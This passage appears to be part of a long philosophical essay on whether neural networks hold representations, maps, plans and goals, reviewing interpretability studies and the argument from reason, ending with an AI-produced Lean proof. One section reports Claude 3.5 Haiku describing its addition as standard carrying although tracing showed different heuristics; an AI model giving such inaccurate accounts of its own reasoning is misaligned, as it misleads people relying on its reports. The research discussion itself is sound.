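Suppose that a researcher overrides the second check and sets its result to "match". The algorithm now answers yes. If the network works the same way, some part of its activations should correspond to that result. Replacing this part with activations from a run with two smiling faces should also change the network's answer to yes. The network implements the algorithm if the two agree after every such change:

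translation of (network's run after a change) = algorithm's run after the corresponding change

The part that corresponds to the second check can then have the content "these two match" because of its place in the procedure. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, so their account does not explain how a network's states come to be about anything in the first place.

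In a network trained on this puzzle, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm, but the researchers found a match after rotating the space of activations. The fruit sorter is similar, since the sum of its two activations corresponds to the fruit, but neither activation does alone.

This freedom to translate is a problem because a sufficiently complicated translation can perform the computation itself, just as a long enough codebook could turn any novel into any other. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no limit on the translation, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, given a few mild assumptions about the network's size and layers. Geiger and colleagues compare this result with Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, because neither restricts the mapping between the machine and what it supposedly contains.

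They accept that the network implements all these algorithms, but not that each one explains its behaviour. A good explanation also predicts what will happen in new cases. If a child solved the puzzle with faces by comparing pairs, the child should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down. They cite work in which simple, linear translations helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira. This restriction is sensible, although it makes representation depend partly on what we want to predict.

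The choice of algorithm also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a network follows an algorithm for identifying matching pairs, except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. The network seems to misrepresent that pair, but a second algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly and implies no mistake. This is a new form of the disjunction problem. To call the result an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well. We can defend that preference if the simpler algorithm predicts more new cases, or if the network's training treated such answers as errors.

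### Features and whole propositions

The fruit sorter's state stands for a property, whereas beliefs and goals concern whole propositions that can be true or false, such as "the room is at 17 degrees". Chalmers argues that we need more than a list of active concepts to understand an AI system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we know the full proposition, we still don't know whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

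Researchers have looked for propositions in neural networks for some years. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to test whether a model's activations encoded the truth of statements about a short text, such as "the chest contains a key". Many methods, however, treat the activations for a sentence as a sum of lists of numbers, one for each concept. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Sums do not depend on order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

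McCoy and colleagues proposed that networks multiply each word by a role before adding. To take the simplest case, let "cats" be 2 and "dogs" be 3, let the role of subject be (1, 0) and the role of object (0, 1), and ignore the verb:

cats chase dogs: 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)

dogs chase cats: 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2)

They fitted equations of this kind to a variety of networks, including seven large language models. When they replaced a network's own activations with the calculated ones, its behaviour changed little. In one intervention on "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as though the lawyer was the clever one. An equation fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked on sentences in which it was. This suggests that the networks combine words with roles rather than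 storing each combination separately.

When a text says several things about each object, a model must keep track of the relation as well as the object. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied such texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, for instance ones about where a table was made and where a brush was designed. They found that the activations for an answer such as "France" encode two numbers, one for the object and one for the relation, each following the order in which the text introduces them. The two numbers work like a row and column in a grid. When Dai and colleagues shifted one of them, the model became more likely to give the answer from the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the activations along the directions that encode these numbers sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

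These experiments are good evidence that language models build something like propositions out of smaller parts and use them. They are weaker evidence about belief, since a model could track what a text says in this way whether the text was history or fiction. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) instead interprets each neuron as a reason that favours certain propositions with certain strengths. Williams and colleagues still consider it an open question whether and how networks construct propositions. There may be no single answer, because one network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, as Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models*.

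### A thermostat, a governor and a network

The fruit sorter's colour state can now stand beside two older devices:

| Test | Thermostat's strip | Governor's arms | Fruit sorter's colour state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Varies with the room's temperature | Vary with the engine's speed, after a lag | Varies with the fruit |
| Use | Works the furnace | Work the steam valve | Decides the answer |
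| Resemblance | Bends further as the room cools | Rise higher as the engine speeds up | Two values for two fruits |
| Source of function | Manufacturer | Watt | Training |
| Possible error | A lamp warms the strip | The belt slips | An orange lamp lights a lemon |

If a state is a representation whenever it carries information that the system uses, all three devices contain representations. This counts against van Gelder's view of the governor and fits Chalmers's view that a thermostat plausibly has representations and goals, if not beliefs in the ordinary sense. It also supports the claim that purpose requires representation, but makes that claim nearly trivial, because nearly every device with feedback would contain a representation.

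If a representation must have a function and be capable of error, whether a state qualifies depends on where its function comes from. The thermostat's strip and the governor's arms have functions they can fail to perform only because people gave them those functions. If functions given by a designer count, both still qualify as representations. Otherwise their content is borrowed, as Mays and Searle would say, and the devices are purposive machines with no representations of their own. The fruit sorter's colour state is harder to dismiss as borrowed because it came from training.

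Harding, citing van Gelder, also considers whether the behaviour can be explained clearly without representations. For the thermostat and the governor it can, which supports the critics of representation. But nobody could work out what a network that compares pairs will do with a new pair of symbols by reading through its weights, even though the weights determine it. The answer is obvious from the description "it checks whether each pair matches". This supports MacKay and Dennett, who held that such a description can be true alongside a complete mechanical one.

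None of these results shows that a machine needs an internal model. The colour state registers the fruit in front of the camera and predicts nothing. The fruit sorter labels each photograph once and cannot detect or correct a mistake, so it is not purposive. A machine can therefore have representations without pursuing a goal.

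## What has been found inside neural networks that pursue goals

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Like the fruit sorter, it pursues no goal, because its training rewarded correct predictions, not winning. Its input is a list of the game's moves, without the board. Tracking the board from this list takes some work, because each move turns over the discs it traps, and a disc may change colour many times in one game.

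The network's activations represented the board anyway. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this representation as causally relevant, meaning that the network's predictions depend on it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that even a linear probe, the simplest kind, could read the board from the activations, and that researchers could also edit the representation.

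These experiments therefore show that a network can contain information about the board and use it. They also show a kind of error, though only one that the researchers caused, because the edited board no longer matches the game described by the list of moves. But representing the current position is different from planning. A person can list the legal moves without thinking about what the opponent will do next.

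### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether a network represents future moves in a game. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with a separate search through possible continuations. They used only the network, which takes a single position as input and suggests a move. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes the words of a text.

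In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because of the later checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice before the rook moves there.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They recorded the activations for the altered board and inserted them, one square at a time, while the network processed the original. In the tenth of its 15 layers, inserting them at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) had an effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a reduction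 from 50 to only 37 per cent.

Transformers move information between positions through attention heads. One head often carried information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the single number that controls this transfer to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the damage was at least equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a probe that identified the third move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

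This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. However, Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed likely to require looking ahead, keeping about 22,500 of 900,000. Many involve sacrifices, and the results were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. The researchers also followed only the best line of play, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a good deal between positions.

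The network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present, and in 97 per cent of cases the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

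The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations against this tendency, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network has represented the future wrongly, because in these puzzles it had represented the winning line correctly but something else determined its move.

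### Plans in a box-pushing game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

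The agent's internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for each square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". With 32 inputs and five possible outputs, a probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than probes given the same squares of the visible board instead of the activations.

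The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In a few examples, a longer route replaced an obvious but impossible one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate during the wait.

Next they tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. To make a square's activations represent a particular answer, they added the probe's weights for that answer to those activations. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison,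 they did the same with random weights of similar overall size.

| Layer | Agent's own route changed (%) | With random weights (%) | Box's route changed (%) | With random weights (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied widely from one set to another. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it. The result for boxes in the third layer is harder to explain this way, because random weights hardly ever worked there.

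Bush and colleagues also examined the agent at intervals during training. It began to benefit from extra time to think at about the point when the probes could decode its plans well. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes decode. The evidence that its plans can be in error is weaker. A decoded route through a wall is a false prediction about where a box will go. The agent corrected some such routes, but Bush and colleagues give examples rather than a count.

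The plans contain predictions about the world, so this agent has more of an internal model than Brooks's can-collecting robot needed. But the plans don't establish whether the agent represents its goal. A successful intervention changed the route, but the agent still pushed every box onto a target.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a language model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet. A model that plans represents the rhyming word early, and this influences the words that lead up to it, whereas a model that improvises writes most of the line and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

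In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how, they trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the network's own units. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

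They then intervened on the original network. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to suit. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. A couplet about moonlight, for example, ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

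These results show that the model contains the relevant information and uses it, and the changes to the middle of the line are especially convincing. Still, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they mostly report the successes. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

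*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of planning in 23 models that anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers altered the activations at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, which worked to some extent on every model. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the middle of the second line had been written to lead up to it. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

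Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a higher standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where an internal state counts as planning only if it causes a later word and also causes earlier words that lead up to it. For example, after the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant", but "a" if it is going to say "bookkeeper". Predicting later words from the activations is not enough, since a researcher could also do this with a model that counted 0, 2, 4, 6.

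Of the five Qwen-3 models Hanna and Ameisen examined most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had got the article wrong. This is planning, but only one word ahead. In couplets, they could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words the models then wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did.

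Part of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues concerns where to intervene. A model that had not planned to rhyme with "night" could still use the sound of "fright" to choose a rhyme when it needed one, so changing the activations at "fright" could change the rhyme even without planning. The line break is a better place to intervene because it has no sound of its own.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. In those two models, the information at the line break is like the background brightness in the fruit sorter, which a probe could read but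 the network did not use.

Even Gemma may represent only the sound to be matched at the line break, and not a particular word. The evidence that a model picks specific words a whole line ahead therefore comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, agree that planning becomes stronger in larger models. All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

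### Comparing an agent's moves with its map

Arghal and colleagues studied both behaviour and internal states in one experiment. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a freely available language model from OpenAI, guide an agent through a grid to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, with letters for the agent and the goal and a symbol for each wall, and chose one step at a time. It chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no detectable difference.

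The researchers then trained probes to predict what was on each square, using only the model's activations just after it had processed the prompt. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe labelled 39 per cent of squares correctly and a small neural network 76 per cent. The decoded maps were blurred. They usually labelled the goal square correctly, but often labelled its neighbours as the goal too. The best estimate of the goal's position was still, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

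The model may make a wrong move because its map of the grid is wrong. For example, it may step left because its map shows the goal on the left when the goal is really on the right. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

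This would be valuable evidence of error, because the model would be acting on a false representation that nobody had planted. But some of the agreement must be luck, since in open ground two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. The opposite comparison also raises doubts about their interpretation. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right in the real grid 87 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 61 per cent on the largest. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of all moves were right in the real grid and only 82.5 per cent were right on the decoded map.

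Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking one position each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. However, allowing more candidates also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

They also decoded plans. GPT-OSS-20B writes out some reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its activations before and after. Their decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, against 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The probes' accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards. The model may no longer need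 a detailed map once it has chosen a move.

The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved and inserted them while the model processed the original grid. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them at every layer always did. But replacing all the activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so this result is weak evidence about which internal state matters. The experiment provides clear evidence that the model holds information about the grid and suggestive evidence that this information can be wrong, but it does not establish that the model uses the maps the probes decoded.

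### Good answers without the expected model

Other experiments have found networks that perform well without the internal structure one might expect. Arithmetic is a useful test because researchers can compare a network's method with a standard one. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic by combining many small heuristics rather than following one general algorithm.

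Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses a memorised table of final digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one.

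These heuristics are flexible. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Such a feature qualifies as a representation by the tests of information and use. The finding is evidence that the model lacks a single general procedure for addition, but not that it lacks internal states with content.

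Heuristics and longer chains of reasoning can coexist in the same network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". It also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

An experiment on planetary motion poses a more serious challenge to claims about world models. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes how Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits. Its predictions were very accurate, but the researchers found no sign of gravitational force in its internal representations, even though the network was the size of GPT-2 and was trained on 20 billion tokens, or pieces of data.

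*From Kepler to Newton* compares two kinds of internal model to the work of the two astronomers. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton explained them by a force. Both accounts predict where Mars will be next year. But if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape according to Newton's laws, while a curve fitted to its past positions would predict that it keeps going round. A network that has learned only the curve has an internal model, but the wrong kind for predicting what would happen if the forces changed.

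A network can learn facts perfectly and still fail to connect them. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tested small transformers on an artificial world in which some steps reverse others, so the way back from B to A can be inferred from the way from A to B. Networks trained to predict the next state learned every step they had seen. They were right less than 1 per cent of the time on average, no better than guessing, on steps they had not seen but could have inferred. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help.

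A network with the same design got 97 per cent of the unseen steps right when it was trained on the same paths in a way that required it to combine steps. The failure therefore came from how the networks learned, not from a limit on what they can represent. The failure does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers agents that succeed at a wide range of long goals, but it does show that predicting familiar steps perfectly cannot take the place of succeeding at such goals.

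### Maps, plans and goals

An internal map represents how things are, a plan represents what the agent will do, and a representation of a goal specifies what would count as success. The experiments provide much more evidence for some of these than for others.

| Network | What researchers read | Kind of state | Did changing it change the output? | Evidence of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
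| Othello predictor | Discs on the board | Map | Yes | Only after an edit |
| Chess network | A later move | Plan | Yes | Wrong moves despite correct look-ahead |
| Sokoban agent | Future steps and pushes | Plan | Yes | A few impossible routes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Last word of the next line | Plan or short-term goal | Yes | None |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Walls, agent and goal square | Map | Not at any single layer | Suggestive |

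There is good evidence that at least some networks contain maps and plans, although the least studied part of that evidence concerns naturally occurring error, which the strict definition of representation requires. Evidence that networks represent goals is much scarcer, partly because of the agents researchers have chosen to study. The Sokoban agent has only ever tried to put boxes on targets, and the chess network's training always favoured the same result. Neither needs anything inside it that varies with the goal, just as a homing torpedo needs no internal record that its targets are ships. A probe learns by comparing cases that differ, so it could not find a representation of the goal in an agent that has only ever had one goal.

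GPT-OSS-20B takes its instructions from a prompt, so it could in principle represent different goals, but in the probe experiments the instruction was always to reach the square marked G. The probes decoded G's location, which is a fact about the grid, and estimated the distance to it with an average error of about three steps. Neither result shows that an internal state marks G as the goal. A better test would keep the grid the same, tell the model to go somewhere else, and look for an internal state that changed with the instruction and redirected the agent when researchers altered it.

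The behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B suggests that such a test would be worth running. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. If so, something other than the stated goal was influencing its moves, but they did not look inside the network to see whether it represented the key as a goal.

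The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the nearest thing in these experiments to a represented goal. It specifies how the line should end and influences the words on the way there, and changing it makes the model write towards a different ending. However, it lasts for only one line, and its features are not specific to goals. The "green" feature, for example, also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model wrote towards "green" only when this feature was active at the line break, and that applying the same change elsewhere in the couplet had no effect on the rhyme.

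## Whether a mechanism's conclusions can be rationally justified

A plan for pushing boxes only has to work, but a diagnosis or a proof must also be justified. According to an old argument, no conclusion produced by a mechanism can be justified. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane applied this argument to his own brain in 1927. He wrote that if the motions of atoms wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. They might be sound chemically without being sound logically. He would therefore have no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms.

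The passage appears in Dangerous Idea's *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), a blog post about Haldane's later change of mind. Haldane was an atheist, so he was not trying to defend belief in God. But even if atoms determine what someone believes, it doesn't follow, as his argument requires, that reasons played no part, unless a belief cannot depend on both.

### Lewis's argument and Anscombe's reply

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, quoted Haldane in his book *Miracles* (1947) and tried to fill this gap. His target was naturalism, the view that nature is a single system of causes with nothing outside it. From the extract in Oppy (2022), *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, and a rule that Lewis stated elsewhere in the chapter, one can set out the argument like this:

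1. If naturalism is true, every thought is wholly the product of nature's system of causes.
2. That system is not rational, so every thought results from irrational causes.
3. We should not trust a thought that irrational causes fully explain.
4. Therefore, if naturalism is true, we should not trust any thought.
5. Belief in naturalism is itself a thought, so naturalists should not trust it.

Lewis supported the rule about irrational causes with the example of two men who think a dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled. The other was bitten by a black dog as a child and has feared black dogs ever since. Both histories explain why the men believe the dog is dangerous, but only the muzzling is evidence that it is.

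The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at a meeting of the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948, pointing out that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Prejudice and wishful thinking are irrational, and we distrust beliefs that come from them because they push people towards a conclusion whatever the facts. A non-rational cause is merely something that doesn't reason. Oppy's example is the tree in his garden, which sometimes causes him to think that there is a tree there. The tree is not rational, but this is hardly a reason to doubt the thought.

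Anscombe also considered an argument printed in a book. Machinery put the words on the page, and one could explain the position of every letter without mentioning logic. That explanation does not make the argument any less valid. We judge whether the argument is valid by reading it and checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

This refutes the 1947 version, because the rule about distrusting thoughts is plausible only for causes such as the childhood bite, whereas naturalism implies only that thoughts have causes like the tree. However, a page doesn't believe what is printed on it, while a person can believe a conclusion, so we can ask both whether the person's argument is good and whether it is why they believe the conclusion. For example, someone might memorise a valid proof for an exam but believe the theorem only because a teacher said it was true.

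### The argument that reasons must do some work

In the 1960 edition of *Miracles*, Lewis replaced "irrational" with "non-rational" and relied on two meanings of "because". The word introduces a cause in "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", and a ground for believing he is ill in "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet". Lewis argued that an inference gives us knowledge only if we believe the conclusion because we see that the ground supports it. He thought that if a chain of natural causes already accounts for the belief, seeing the ground plays no part in explaining it.

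In *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, Taliaferro (2025) defends a similar argument. Suppose someone looking for the smallest perfect number (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) notices that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and answers "6". Taliaferro maintains that her reasoning is part of the causal explanation of her answer, and that an account without it omits the most important part. He quotes Anscombe's remark that a man's thought is rational if his reasons are good and "genuinely his reasons", whatever causal statement is true of him, but objects that the causal statement has to include the man's reasoning.

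He seems right about this, but naturalists can agree. Oppy holds that mental processes are processes in networks of neurons, shaped by evolution and by a person's surroundings, so an account of those processes already includes the reasoning. MacKay's idea that mechanical and mental descriptions can both be true also allows for this. Taliaferro replies that if only physical properties have effects, then what a thought is about has no effects. To answer him, a naturalist has to show how a physical process could go one way rather than another because one claim follows from another.

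Haldane had become a materialist by 1940, but he did not answer his own argument against materialism until 1954, in an article called "I Repent an Error". According to a summary by Benjamin Fain, given in Dangerous Idea, Haldane pointed out that computers obey both the laws of physics and the laws of logic. A brain might therefore obey both.

### Popper's thermometer

In "Language and the Body-Mind Problem" (1953), the philosopher Karl Popper denied that a physical device, as such, can describe or argue, and he did not accept that computers settle the question. He distinguished four functions of language: expressing an inner state, signalling to others, describing and arguing. Expressing and signalling can be purely physical, and a thermometer on a wall does both. But descriptions are true or false, and arguments are valid or invalid. Popper thought that a thermometer no more describes the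 temperature than a pen describes what its owner writes about, and that we hold the thermometer's maker responsible for any description it gives.

Popper argued for this using an apparent mechanical model of naming, a machine that says "Mike" whenever a ginger cat appears in front of it. The causes of the sound include the cat, the light it reflects and the current in the machine, and they go back to long before the cat appeared. He argued that only our interpretation picks out the cat from this chain of causes as the thing named.

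In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neuroscientist John Eccles, Popper returned to Haldane's argument. Popper maintained that computers work according to logic because people who understood logic designed them to.

The cat machine raises the same difficulty as the disjunction problem, which theories of function try to solve without appealing to an interpreter. But suppose Popper was right that devices never describe anything themselves. A person can still write a sound proof with a pen, which describes nothing. Popper's argument therefore concerns who is describing or arguing, and leaves open whether we are justified in accepting the output.

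### How an adding machine gets 12

The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Haugeland explained how a device can follow logical rules without using the meanings of its symbols. A formal rule applies to symbols because of their shape or voltage, not their meaning. Haugeland wrote in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) that if you "take care of the syntax", the semantics will take care of itself. For example, a machine can follow the rule "given *P* and *if P then Q*, print *Q*" by matching shapes. If the sentences it starts with are true, so is the sentence it prints.

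Addition shows why this works. In binary notation the columns are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. An electronic adder handles one column at a time, starting with the ones column. Each column has three input wires, for the two digits and any carry. A lamp lights if an odd number of these wires are live, and a wire to the next column becomes live if at least two are.

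| Column | Digit of 7 | Digit of 5 | Carry in | Lamp | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lamps for eight and four are lit, which makes 12. The circuit responds only to whether wires are live, but in every column

first digit + second digit + carry in = lamp + (2 × carry out)

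One can check this for zero, one, two and three live wires. A carry counts as two units in the column it leaves, which equals one unit in the next column, so carrying doesn't change the total. The lamps therefore show the correct total for any two numbers whose sum fits on them.

The equation 7 + 5 = 12 would be true even if nobody had ever built an adder. The machine's design ensures that its lamps show the correct sum. This partly answers Taliaferro, since the currents flow as they do because an engineer arranged them to match the logical relations between premises and conclusions.

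Popper could reply by reading the lamps and wires the other way round, so that a live wire or a lit lamp means 0 and a dead or dark one means 1. The same inputs are now 8 and 10, and the lamps show 3. The circuit hasn't changed, but it is no longer adding those two numbers. The machine adds only under a particular reading, which people supply. Once they have fixed the reading, though, they don't have to supply the answers, because the lamps will correctly show even a sum that nobody has ever worked out.

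### Four sources of credentials

A broken adding machine that always shows 12 would give the same correct answer to 7 + 5 as the working adder. It would be right for seven of the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9. Its answer to 7 + 5 is merely lucky because it would also have shown 12 for 7 + 6.

A conclusion can have rational credentials of at least four kinds, and the adder can supply some of them but not others:

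| Source | What it takes | In the case of 7 + 5 | Must the machine's states mean something to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid argument | The conclusion follows from premises that are true | The column equation, applied four times | No |
| Reliable process | The process gives right answers over a range of cases | The adder is right for every sum up to 15 | No |
| Independent check | Another method would probably expose a mistake | Someone counts out seven beans and five more | No |
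| Grasp of the reasons | The reasoner accepts the conclusion because it sees that the reasons support it | A person follows the columns and sees why carrying works | Yes |

A valid argument needs meaning somewhere, because marks without meaning cannot be true or false. But the marks can get their meaning from people, as they do in Anscombe's printed book. A reliable process also needs meaning that people can supply, since someone has to decide what counts as a right answer. A reliable machine might use representations with content of their own, but the adder shows that a machine can be reliable without them.

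A check is useful only to the extent that it is independent of what it checks. If two calculators each get one sum in a thousand wrong, and their errors are independent, both will get the same sum wrong about once in a million. If they contain the same faulty chip, the second calculator provides almost no check on the first.

Of the four credentials, only a grasp of the reasons belongs to whoever draws the conclusion. It requires at least internal states with content, since a reasoner cannot see that one claim supports another without representing both. Lewis and Taliaferro would also require conscious awareness, while someone closer to Dennett might be satisfied if the system used the reasons flexibly enough. The Chinese room is an argument that computers lack this grasp. Even if it succeeds, the room's answers may have the other three credentials.

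### A proof that nobody has read

In 2026 mathematicians had to accept or reject a result on almost exactly these terms. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has precise consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code, with no readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, a mathematician would need about five years of full-time work to read it.

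The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take people a very long time to write. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

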